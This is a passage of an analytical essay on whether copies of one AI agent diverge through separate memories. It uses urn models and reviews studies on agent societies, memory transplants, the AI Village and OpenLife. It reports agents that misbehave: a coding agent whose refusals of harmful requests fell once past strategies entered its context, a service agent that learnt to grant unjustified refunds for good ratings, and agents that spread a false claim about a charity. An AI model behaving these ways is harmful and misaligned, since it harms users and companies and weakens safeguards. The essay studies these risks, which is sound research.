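With $a=b=50$, two copies might settle at 47 and 53 per cent, a difference few managers would notice. The records count for more than the weights only after a copy has handled more than 100 late orders, and by then the records are usually close to an even split.

The urn is only an illustration. These values of $a$ and $b$ are arbitrary, not estimated from any agent's behaviour, and real tasks vary far more than a series of identical late orders.

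### What happens when the rule changes

In the basic urn, a copy's behaviour reflects all of its records in proportion. Many memory systems show the model only a few entries, which can allow one method to dominate. Suppose the software retrieves only the method the copy has used most often. The copy follows that method nine times out of ten and otherwise tosses a coin, as it also does when there is a tie. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of using the leading method each time. Once a copy has phoned about its first late order, the chance that email ever draws level is only $0.05/0.95$, or 1 in 19. Two copies are equally likely to end up in agreement or 90 percentage points apart, so the average gap rises from 33 points to 45. If the copy always followed the retrieved method, it would repeat its first choice every time.

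Forgetting can make the outcome of early accidents more extreme when the store of records is small. Suppose a copy has room for 20 records and starts with ten calls and ten emails. For each late order, it picks a record at random, uses the same method again, and saves a new record in place of a randomly chosen old one. The number of calls in the store drifts until it reaches 0 or 20, then stays there because the copy has no record of the other method and never explores. This takes about 270 late orders on average, and half of all copies end up with only calls and half with only emails. In a store of unlimited size, the share of calls would eventually hold steady because each new record would matter less than the last, but a store of fixed size never gains that stability. Occasionally trying a method that is missing from the store would prevent the permanent lock-in.

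Feedback about results can remove the dependence on history. Suppose phoning gets an answer 80 per cent of the time and email 60 per cent. Every copy that records its successes and failures, and keeps trying both methods now and then, will eventually find that phoning works better, whatever it did first. Continued trials matter because early results can mislead. After five tries of each method, there is a 14 per cent chance that email has the better record, and a copy that then gave up phoning would never discover its mistake. After 100 tries of each, the chance is below one in a thousand.

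Wang and colleagues built a selector that works along these lines. It chooses among four ways of using old records, such as imitating past successes or analysing past failures. Each option $\mu$ gets the score

$$\hat r_\mu+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n_\mu}}$$

where $\hat r_\mu$ is its average result on similar tasks, $N$ is the number of similar past attempts, and $n_\mu$ is the number of those that used this option. The second term is a bonus for options that the agent has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its size. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the selector did better than random choice and better than always using any one of the three options that involve writing guidance. Wang and colleagues did not test whether separate copies would come to make the same choices.

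Feedback can make copies more alike only where the results show which choice is better. A purchasing department can count how often suppliers answer the phone, but its delivery records can't show whether getting an order a day sooner is worth 50 euros or 200. And if two suppliers perform equally well, the results give a copy no reason to abandon an accidental preference for one. This suggests that feedback should correct habits more reliably than working priorities or aims.

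### What pulls copies back together?

Shared weights are one factor that limits divergence, as the case of $a=b=50$ showed. They can also strongly favour one method. With $a=90$ and $b=10$, nearly every copy would end up phoning between 84 and 96 per cent of the time.

Fresh instructions are another force, because they reach every copy regardless of its history. Suppose the manager's instructions decide the method for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of late orders, choosing phone and email equally often, while the copy's records decide the rest. If $x$ is the share of calls among $n$ records, the average change in $x$ with the next order is

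$$\frac{\varepsilon\left(\tfrac12-x\right)}{n+1}$$

This always pulls the share back towards one half, so all copies eventually agree, but a difference can last for a copy's whole working life. Suppose a copy made phone calls about eight of its first ten late orders, a share of 80 per cent. The average share will take about 10,000 orders to fall to 65 per cent if instructions decide one order in ten, but only 40 if they decide every second order.

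There is some experimental evidence that drift levels off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite a passage under fixed constraints while the user asked for changes that conflicted with them, such as a personal anecdote in an academic text. They also had models play customers with set goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn, they compared the model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. They measured the difference using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different.

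The divergence did not keep rising as the conversations went on. Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next,

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=u+vD_t$$

so that the divergence stops changing, on average, at $-u/v$. For Llama 3.1 8B, $u$ was 29.2 and $v$ was −1.43, which puts this equilibrium at 20.4. When the researchers restated the goal during the conversation, the estimate fell to 17.6. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. In the customer conversations, reminders reduced the average divergence of all three models by between 6 and 12 per cent.

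Dongre and colleagues' results are good evidence that drift did not build up over these conversations, but much weaker evidence that a force pulls the model back towards equilibrium. They interpret the negative slope $v$ as such a force, but a slope of −1 would also appear if each turn's divergence were an independent random draw around a fixed average, since an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. Three of their six estimates lay between −0.96 and −1.05.

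The conversations were also short, with eight turns in the rewriting task, and the models had no memory store to carry their choices into later sessions. Even a stable level of drift would not show that copies stay alike. In the Pólya urn, each copy's behaviour settles, but at a different level from other copies. Two copies could also stay equally far from GPT-4.1 while moving away from each other. To test for a common equilibrium, researchers would need to start several copies with different histories and check whether they return to the same behaviour.

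### Does a model's own writing bind it more than other text?

A copy writes most of the text in its memory store itself. If models give extra weight to text they wrote, these notes will influence the copy's later choices, and through them its later notes, more than the information in the notes justifies.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), an early study of this question, borrowed a method from research on *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. People who write an essay against their own view often shift towards the essay's position, especially if they believe they chose to write it. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him from its general knowledge. Its ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay.

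In a second study with 900 runs, the researchers ordered some runs to write a particular essay and told others they could choose freely, but hinted at which essay would be more useful. The gap in ratings between favourable and hostile essays was 3.2 standard deviations without the choice and 4.2 with it. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o had something that functions like a human sense of self, though they left open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

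Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reran the first study three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. The model's ratings shifted in both cases, which suggests that any one-sided text in the context can move a model's later answers. The experiments did not vary whether the model was offered a choice, so they do not explain that part of the original finding. Cummins and colleagues argued that models often respond to small changes in wording and that this requires no sense of self. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, replied that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance, and presented new data against the critique.

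Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of authorship more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, gave it either no advice or advice that supposedly came from another model, and then asked for a final answer. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see it and 32.5 per cent when it could not. When the researchers said that the first answer came from a different model, the effect disappeared, with rates of 33.2 per cent when the answer was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

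When the researchers gave the model an easy task, picking the even number out of two, and showed it a wrong answer as its own, it changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it was not simply copying what it saw. Its earlier answer therefore seems to influence it most when it is unsure, as a purchasing agent often is about suppliers. A copy might stick to a note labelled as its own more firmly than to the same note labelled as a colleague's. This is an extrapolation, since Kumaran and colleagues studied two-step conversations, not memory files that last for months.

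The same experiment also found an opposing effect. When the first answer was hidden, advice against it reduced the model's confidence 2.6 times as much as the rules of probability would justify. When the answer was visible, the ratio was still 2.0 after the researchers corrected for the added confidence from seeing it. A copy whose manager often questions its habits might therefore give them up quite easily, while one that works alone could keep them much longer. Criticism doesn't always have this effect, though, as the AI Village agents showed with their invented document.

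## Do copies with separate memories come to behave differently?

Copies with separate memories come to write down different things, deal with different partners and take up different projects. There is much less evidence that the memories cause these differences, or that the differences last. A good test would start many copies of one model from identical text, let each keep its own memory, and compare them with copies whose memories had been wiped or swapped. Each of the main experiments so far has done only part of this.

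### Identical agents on a grid

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes an early test of whether identical agents develop individual characters. Ten agents moved around a 50-by-50 grid, all using Llama 2 7B, a small and now outdated model from 2023. They started with no assigned personality and no memories, so they differed only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, an agent sent a message to anyone within five squares, rewrote a short summary of its situation, which was its only memory, and chose where to move.

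Takata and his co-workers gave the agents a Myers-Briggs test, which uses 93 questions to sort people into 16 personality types. At the start, nine of the ten agents came out as INFJ. After 100 steps, the agents were spread across five types, with four agents in the largest group.

All ten agents changed type, but this is less dramatic than it sounds. On three of the test's four scales, they had started close to the midpoint, where a few changed answers are enough to change the type. They also moved partly in the same direction, with eight ending on the "thinking" side of a scale where only one had started. The test questions came with the agent's latest summary, so the answers, like the anxiety scores, may only continue that text.

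In one useful control, the agents could not hear each other and fewer personality types appeared, so some of the variety came from conversation. But the experiment had no condition in which agents could talk without remembering. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) similarly criticizes this line of work for observing that agents become different but leaving the mechanism implicit.

In a later study, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), the same team used a stronger model, GPT-4o, and placed 20 agents around a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents again began without memories, and each could keep a note of up to 280 characters from one step to the next. The prompt gave them no task.

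Over 1,000 steps the agents' notes stayed distinct, while their messages fell into three common kinds: invitations from agents walking to the bar, plans to wait from groups outside, and cheerful remarks from those inside. The same agent could send all three at different times, so the messages depended more on where an agent was than on which agent it was. In one run, Agent 18 repeatedly left the crowded bar and told the others it was making space for them. No other agent took on this role, but a single case could easily be due to chance.

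Takata and colleagues then looked at ten runs, and attendance settled slightly above 12 in every one. When the researchers changed the word "bar" to "library", the agents stopped gathering in groups before going in. The copies had apparently all learnt in training that people go to bars together and to libraries alone, and this shared knowledge shaped their behaviour more visibly than anything in their individual notes.

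Agents that stayed after the bar became crowded had already been inside longer than those that left, which fits the idea that an agent's past makes it more likely to keep doing what it was doing. They may have stayed because of their notes, but their position or companions could also explain it, and the study had no agents without notes for comparison.

### The same society, run ten times

A single run cannot show which differences between agents would recur and which were accidents. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues ran one simulated society ten times to distinguish them. The society had 50 agents, all using the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each had a fixed written persona and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group channels,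 and the software woke any agent that had been inactive for half an hour.

The ten runs lasted about 700 hours in total. They started with the same personas, memories and schedules, so only random sampling and the resulting timing of the agents' turns could make them differ. In every run, the agents' contact was broad at first, then narrowed to a few lasting pairs. Of 37 measures of the society as a whole, 32 were stable across runs, meaning that their standard deviation was less than 0.71 times their average. That threshold is lenient, but most measures were far below it, with a median ratio of 0.17 among the 31 that Alisch and colleagues plotted.

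Agents' lives can differ greatly from run to run even when their society is stable. In the Pólya urn, the average share of phone calls stayed at one half while the individual copies' shares diverged. Comparing who paired up with whom in each run can help show whether something similar happened here.

Alisch and colleagues counted two agents as a lasting pair once they had been in contact for seven hours in a row. About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs reached this point in each run. Over the ten runs, 544 different pairs did so at least once, and 370 of them did so in only one run. The numbers of pairs that formed in at least two, three, four, five, six and seven runs were 174, 56, 23, 6, 2 and 1. From these counts, the chance that a pair found in one run also formed in any other given run is

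$$\frac{2\,(174+2\cdot 56+3\cdot 23+4\cdot 6+5\cdot 2+6\cdot 1)}{9\cdot 806}\approx 0.11$$

The numerator counts each repeat twice, once for each of the two runs. The denominator is the total number of lasting pairs across the ten runs, 806, multiplied by the nine other runs in which each pair could have formed again.

A lasting pair had about an 11 per cent chance of forming again in another run, compared with 6.6 per cent for two agents picked at random. The researchers also reshuffled the partners while keeping each agent's number of partners the same, and the same calculation on the reshuffled counts gives about 9 per cent. On average, the overlap between runs was therefore somewhat greater than expected from differences in how sociable the agents were. The excess was clearest among the pairs that recurred most, with 23 forming in at least four runs when 12 were expected. In ten runs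 with another model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair formed in four or more.

These results suggest that an agent's persona had a more reliable effect on how many partners it had than on which ones. The choice of partners depended heavily on chance events within a run. Copies with the same starting point therefore behaved differently, but the difference is mild, because an agent that writes to Mary in one run and to Leonard in another may treat both the same way.

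The most direct evidence would be how much the same persona's test results differ between runs. Alisch and colleagues tested the agents' personalities at regular checkpoints but give no figure for this difference.

### Moving one agent's memory into another

The same experiment provides the best evidence that memory can change behaviour. In a separate run, the researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then swapped either personas or memories between this agent and 20 ordinary ones, and gave every combination a set of 40 tasks. Results are on a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary group and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

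| Persona | Memory | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.90 |

Replacing only an ordinary agent's memory moved its score from 0.19 to 0.60, 59 per cent of the way to the authoritarian agent's score. Replacing only its persona moved the score 53 per cent of the way. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 cases, but the difference was small.

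Alisch and colleagues also exchanged some agents' memories inside the running society, this time along with their conversation histories. By then the authoritarian agent had stopped taking part. An ordinary agent that received the authoritarian agent's memory and history also did nothing for 24 hours, while an unchanged copy of the same ordinary agent took 49 actions in that time.

In another test, two active agents had their memories and histories exchanged. One of them, Leonard, had a lasting partner called Mary. The agent that received Leonard's memory and history addressed 1,148 messages to particular agents in a day, compared with 53 from its unchanged copy, and 37 per cent of the recipient's messages went to Leonard's old partners. Mary, whose own memory was unchanged, stopped writing to the agent that had lost Leonard's memory and began writing to the one that had gained it. In an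 office, a supplier might likewise follow a familiar correspondent to a new address without knowing that only a memory file had moved.

The transplant experiment shows that a memory can carry a difference in character from one agent to another, but it doesn't show whether experience alone can create such a difference. The agents had different personas from the start, and an authoritarian persona will choose what to record and describe it in an authoritarian voice. Testing the effect of experience alone would require exchanging memories between two runs of the *same* persona. The evidence is also narrow, because all 20 tested exchanges involved the same authoritarian agent and used one model.

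### What agents do when nobody gives them a task

Shared weights might influence an agent most when it has nothing to do. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory they could write to and search, told them they had no task and could do what they wanted, and ran each model three times. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from each cycle carried over to the next. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

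| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two runs of the same model fell into the same pattern in 11 of 18 possible comparisons (61 per cent), compared with 37 of 135 (27 per cent) for runs of different models. The model therefore made a large difference to how an agent behaved, although the Grok 4 runs show that it need not determine the pattern.

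Agents that followed the same pattern could still pursue quite different subjects. One o3 agent spent its ten cycles on an algorithm inspired by ants, working through the theory, the code and a list of bugs. One GPT-5 agent repeatedly refined artefacts of its own design, while another built a system for managing knowledge. Small events could also influence what an agent pursued. When an Opus agent asked the human operator about winning and losing, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent then developed the idea that finite things have more meaning.

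The ant project has some features of a local aim, because the agent chose it and kept to it. But the prompt had invited the agent to choose something, and the agent had no assigned work to do instead. The run was also short, at ten cycles, and Szeider used settings that allowed little randomness in word choice, which would make repeated runs more alike than they might be in ordinary use. Szeider ran no agents without a memory, so the experiment can't show how much the memory contributed.

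Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment, reported in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. Three instances of one model talked to one another for 1,000 rounds, with a searchable memory of past conversation, no assigned topic and no outside information. They ran it three times for each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. They measured the distance in meaning between two stretches of text as one minus their cosine similarity, the measure Smallville's software used for relevance, so 0 means the closest possible match.

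The agents kept using new words but hardly moved to new subjects. On average, the last 500 rounds of a conversation were a distance of only 0.19 from the first ten rounds. Separate conversations by the same model also stayed fairly close together. The researchers tried 13 ways of making the agents range more widely, including removing their memory, and none reliably worked. One of these, training that rewarded variety, did push separate runs apart, but only because each run broke down into its own repetitive nonsense.

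This is evidence against copies drifting far apart when they are simply left running with their own memories. Still, some of the figures suggest that each conversation may have settled near an early topic and stayed there, rather than fully converging with the others. With the randomness of word choice set to zero, conversations by the model Phi-4 were 0.45 away from one another but only 0.15 from their own openings. For GPT-4-mini the distances were 0.27 and 0.11. Kong and colleagues also studied a closed conversation. A purchasing agent constantly receives new orders and complaints, which could push copies apart in ways that talking among themselves would not.

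### Memory can change every copy in the same direction

Memory can have a large effect on behaviour without making copies much less alike. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) put 100 agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space where they could approach or avoid one another. Neighbours played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers varied how many past encounters with each neighbour an agent could see.

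| Past encounters remembered | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

The right-hand column is closer to the case of identical copies because those agents had no assigned personalities. Longer memory also reduced their cooperation, but by much less. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with suspicious or disagreeable personalities start the distrust, which then spreads through the group via memory. In the runs with personalities, agents' explanations of their choices also became more negative as their memories grew longer. This effect appeared within the first 30 of 500 steps, before cooperation had settled at its final level.

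If a whole department of copies became less trusting for this reason, comparing them with one another would not reveal it. The average of 50.9 per cent is harder to interpret, because it could mean that half the copies had come to defect consistently or that every copy kept switching between cooperating and defecting. Only the first would be lasting divergence.

An earlier version of the study also reported experiments with a second model, Gemma 3 4B. Hishiki and colleagues have removed them pending further validation, so the remaining results cannot show whether the same history would affect different models in opposite ways.

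*mini-psych-agent* (2026) found another shared effect in agents doing psychological decision tasks. Agents with memories were more likely than people to repeat their earlier decisions. The overall effect of memory had the same direction in all five repeated runs, and differences between runs accounted for only about 2 per cent of its variance, averaged over several tasks and models. This is consistent with memory making every copy more repetitive, but it doesn't show whether the copies repeat the same decisions.

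### Twelve weeks of OpenLife

Short experiments may miss differences that take weeks to develop. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) followed six agents from the project of the same name for about twelve weeks. The project gives its agents long-term memories, internet access and a budget, and lets them decide what to do. The agents also edited the files that described who they were, as agents in other deployments do.

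To measure how distinct the agents had become, the researchers converted their outputs into vectors and calculated a *silhouette score*. For one piece of output, let $a$ be its average distance from the same agent's other outputs and $b$ its average distance from those of the most similar other agent. The score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An average near 0 means the agents' outputs overlap, and an average near 1 means each agent's outputs form a separate cluster. For work the agents did on their own initiative, the score rose from near 0 in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level through June. For their conversations on the chat service Discord, it stayed near 0 throughout.

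The agents' projects show roughly what the score was measuring. The agent sami wrote essays and sold a book of them for 5 dollars, uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv made animations from text characters. Masumori and colleagues point out that the score reflects the agents' concerns and activities and does not measure stable personality.

The six agents used four different models, so it is unclear how much of the measured separation would remain if all six had used one. Sami and uro both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and liv and ne both ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the researchers do not report separate scores for these pairs. The contrast between sami's essays and uro's music does suggest that two agents with the same model can take up different pursuits.

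Differences between the models could help explain the rise in the score even though the models stayed the same, because the agents became freer to act on their own. At first they mostly answered messages. In late April, the researchers removed an instruction that began "You have no independent goals", told the agents they were artificial life, and changed how the agents saw their past conversations. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, which gave any differences between the models more chances to affect what the agents did. The researchers also kept adding tools and rebuilding parts of the system, often at the agents' request, and they acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of these changes.

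The gap between conversation and private work is probably the most useful result. The earlier grid and bar experiments found a similar gap, with agents' messages grouping together while their notes remained individual. The three studies share several researchers and methods, so they are not fully independent. Even so, they give a manager reason not to rely on group chat alone to judge how similar a set of copies is.

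### Character and memory in the AI Village

The AI Village has run for longer. When an agent's memory file there grows too long, the agent has to summarise it. Tekofsky, in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, describes how summarising can entrench an agent's expectations. Suppose an agent has recorded 37 faults in its computer's interface. It then misses a button and records a 38th fault, and a human explains that the interface works and the agent clicked in the wrong place. The agent's memory now contains 38 fault reports and one correction, and a summary will tend to preserve the fault reports.

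After many failures to click buttons, Google's Gemini 2.5 decided that it was trapped and published a plea for help. Humans gave it a pep talk, and it later took on the character of a determined worker who keeps going despite constant bugs. Its memory file came to include reminders not to get discouraged or blame technical problems. Tekofsky thinks the discouraged version would give up on reading its email, while the determined one might eventually answer it. That would be a substantial difference in behaviour between two states of one model, but this is her impression from watching the agents.

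Tekofsky also describes what appears to be the same episode as the one about the missing document that the agents refused to stop believing in. She reports that the file existed, that an agent running on o3 had forgotten to name it, and that humans wrongly said the agents had imagined it. If so, the agents were right to resist correction, and the episode is poor evidence of entrenchment.

*Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an interview about the project, gives a clearer case of a false belief growing through retelling. The agents had built a tool to help people in poverty and offered it to charities. One charity reviewed it and politely declined. The agent that received the reply told the group that the charity had reviewed the tool and thanked them. About ten emails later, the agents were writing that the charity used the tool, and after another ten, that it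 was in use around the world. The whole group came to hold this belief, so the agents drifted together on this fact.

The Village offers little evidence about divergence between copies because its agents mostly run on different models. Its side villages, where agents start with blank memories, come closer to a useful comparison. When Tekofsky asked the agents in one of them to open a Twitter account, the Claude models all refused on ethical grounds or stopped at obstacles such as a check that the user is human. In the main Village, agents had accepted accounts that humans helped them set up. She says agents with long memories sometimes lack objections that fresh agents raise, and that she doesn't know why. One possible explanation is the human help, since accepting an account is easier than creating one.

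Agents also show signs of strong shared tendencies. Two Claude agents, running on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, each started a blog with an essay about what it is like to wonder whether one is conscious, and both essays had exactly the same title. When the Village agents took personality tests, the Claude models decided on a personality in advance and answered to match it, while Gemini 2.5 consulted its memories. A personality test could therefore reveal a difference in history between two copies of Gemini but miss an equally large one between two copies of Claude.

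### How far up the ladder, and how to find out

The evidence is strong for differences in facts, the lowest rung of the ladder. Agents with the same model and the same starting text recorded different things and formed different relationships. There is some evidence of differences in habits, especially from the transplants, which changed how often agents acted and whether they posted publicly or wrote privately. None of these studies tested whether the difference in habits remained after the copies received the same information. None measured how copies trade off competing goals, so they provide little evidence about working priorities. The self-chosen projects in OpenLife and in Szeider's runs are the closest examples of local aims, but no agent in either setting had to sacrifice assigned work to pursue one.

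A cleaner experiment would start 40 copies of one model with the same instructions and an empty memory, then give them three months of purchasing work. Twenty would receive identical orders, and the other twenty would receive different orders from the same general mix. Differences within the first group must begin with chance, while any additional differences in the second would come from experience. Another 20 copies would do the same work but lose their memories after each session.

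At the end, every copy handles the same 100 test orders, with no chance to learn from one before the next. Suppose that copies pass an average of 20 orders to a human for approval. If every copy had the same 20 per cent chance of doing so on each order, their counts would have the standard deviation of 4 given earlier, which is a variance of 16. If the actual variance were 52, the remaining 36 would point to lasting differences between copies, with a standard deviation of

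$$\sqrt{52-16}=6$$

percentage points. Among the copies with wiped memories, the remainder should be close to zero. If it isn't, something other than memory is making the copies differ, perhaps unfinished work left in their files.

The researchers would then exchange memories between copies in the same group. If B starts asking for approval at A's unusual rate after receiving A's memory, the memory caused it. Giving every copy the same full set of facts about suppliers would show how much of the difference came from knowledge alone. Running an unused copy from the first day on the same 100 orders would show how far all the copies had drifted in the same direction.

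## Does accumulated memory change an agent's aims, or only its knowledge and habits?

Experience can change what an agent pursues without giving it a new aim. Suppose that training has left copies A and B with the same disposition to avoid harming people. A saves a report that Harlow, a supplier, will lay off its staff if it loses more orders, so A starts to favour Harlow over cheaper suppliers. B has never read the report and keeps buying from whoever is cheapest. The two copies now favour different suppliers, although their values have not changed.

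### New beliefs under old values

Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that this will be a general problem for agents that learn on the job. An agent's beliefs guide how it applies its goals, and there would be little reason to store a conclusion that didn't affect its actions. Most of what it learns will only help it pursue the same goals more effectively, but some beliefs will change what it treats as important. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from.

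Decision theory separates the two parts of such a choice. Let $s$ stand for a possible state of the world, and $U(a,s)$ for how good action $a$ would be in that state by the copy's own values. For a copy with memory $m$, the expected value of the action is

$$EU(a\mid m)=\sum_s P(s\mid m)\,U(a,s)$$

Memory changes the probabilities $P$ but not $U$. Suppose a cheaper supplier would save 500 euros on an order, and both copies count Harlow's closure as equal to losing 10,000 euros. B thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this order decides whether Harlow closes, so the expected loss is 100 euros and B buys from the cheaper supplier. After reading the report, A puts the chance at 10 per cent and the expected loss at 1,000 euros, so it buys from Harlow.

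This is only a difference in facts on the ladder of differences, and sharing or correcting the report should remove it. Herd's main example is harder to correct. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that some animals or AI systems count as people, and save that conclusion. No delivery record or company document could refute it, because it concerns the meaning of a word in the agent's values. The conclusion changes which outcomes $U$ counts, so it is much closer to a change of aim.

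Herd also suggests that an agent that keeps reflecting on its values may settle on a more consistent set, a process he calls "value crystallization". He leaves open whether the end point would depend heavily on the path or follow predictably from the model's starting state. Copies of one model could settle on different values in the first case, but would all change in the same way in the second.

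Herd offered little evidence. He cited chatbots that had claimed to be self-aware and long conversations between models that had reportedly turned to plotting a revolution, but said he had not examined the reports closely. He proposed testing the idea with existing memory systems.

Commenters mostly accepted the mechanism, but some doubted the strength of the memory systems then available. One said that learning from text in the context is far too weak to matter while the weights stay frozen. Another described ChatGPT's memory as simple retrieval that either brought up a passage from an earlier session or didn't, and had noticed no clear large benefit from it. A commenter with the opposite view predicted that most current alignment methods would fail once AI systems learn from experience. Herd answered that a learning agent still has the trained model at its core, so training that model well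 would still matter.

### Shortcuts from past success

Later experiments have shown that stored text can affect an agent's behaviour enough to matter. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of ordinary programming problems and let it draw up strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4 per cent with them.

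The share of requests that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent, the agent neither refused nor produced what the test counted as a success. The experiment didn't compare the strategies with irrelevant text of the same length, so it can't show whether their content mattered or any long list of coding advice would have had the same effect. Either way, a weaker habit of refusing explains the result without any new aim. The agent answered harmful requests, but nothing suggests that it looked for harmful work.

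*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline in agents that stored experiences only from harmless tasks in a simulated household. In tests every 20 steps, attacks succeeded much more often soon after the agents began using their memories, and no model returned to its initial level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. But the agents kept their memories throughout, so these results don't show that the decline would last if the memories were removed. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested models on the same questions with and without a memory prepared to contain misleading lessons, and unsafe answers were much rarer without it.

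Shao and colleagues also studied agents that learn from customers' reactions. Here it is important to distinguish histories the researchers wrote from those an agent acquired through its own interactions.

For most of the tests, the researchers wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each listed past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassuring patients had earned good feedback, and the new patient had been shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered comfort and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, an average of about 72 per cent of answers followed the pattern of past success at the expense of the user or the company, compared with none when the models had no memory. These cases show how agents respond to a misleading history, but not how often they would collect one.

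Shao and colleagues had a simulated service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B build up its memory by dealing with customers for 100 rounds, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs recorded that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it linked refunds with high ratings. An agent that has learnt this shortcut may offer refunds that nobody requested.

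It's tempting to see this as path dependence, since one customer seems to have changed the agent's behaviour. But a single run can't show whether other copies would escape the shortcut or merely find it at a different time. Suppose each round has a 1 in 60 chance of producing such an incident, and a copy never unlearns the lesson. The chance that exactly one of two copies has learnt it by round 60 is

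$$2\left(\tfrac{59}{60}\right)^{60}\left[1-\left(\tfrac{59}{60}\right)^{60}\right]\approx 0.46$$

An auditor who compared the copies at round 60 would quite likely find a difference between them. By round 300 the chance of a difference is only about 1 per cent, because both copies have almost certainly learnt to give away refunds.

### The same trap for newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the test with 11 newer models and 40 prepared cases. They also tried an instruction meant to stop the models from relying too heavily on their memories. Averaging their results over the 11 models gives these percentages of unsafe answers:

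| Area | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 | 54 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 | 80 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 | 55 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 | 24 |

The sales cases are a poor test of memory, because models gave unsafe answers to nearly half of them even without it. In the customer service cases, memory accounts for almost all of the unsafe answers. Ten of the 11 models gave unsafe answers in at least 90 per cent of these cases when they had the misleading history.

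Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception. It gave no unsafe answers in any area, with or without memory. So a misleading history doesn't always produce bad behaviour, and a department staffed by copies of this model might have avoided the shortcut. But the test used only about ten cases per area, so it could easily have missed rarer failures.

Warnings did not reliably correct the shortcut in these tests. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide independently. Refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, recovering 28 per cent of the earlier drop. In the newer study, the warning reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe sales answers from 100 per cent to zero but left its unsafe service answers at 100 per cent. Two other models, Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B, did worse in sales with the warning than without it. Liu and colleagues concluded that such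 warnings give only superficial protection. However, the misleading history was still in the model's context each time, so these results do not show that its influence lasts after the history is removed.

### A preference in the wrong place

An agent can also misapply a preference it has recorded correctly. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MEMDRIFT, 105 scenarios in which an agent must choose the settings for a professional task. The agent's memory contains five or six episodes from the user's private life. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue. It should choose a comprehensive check of the data, but the memory may lead it to choose a quick one.

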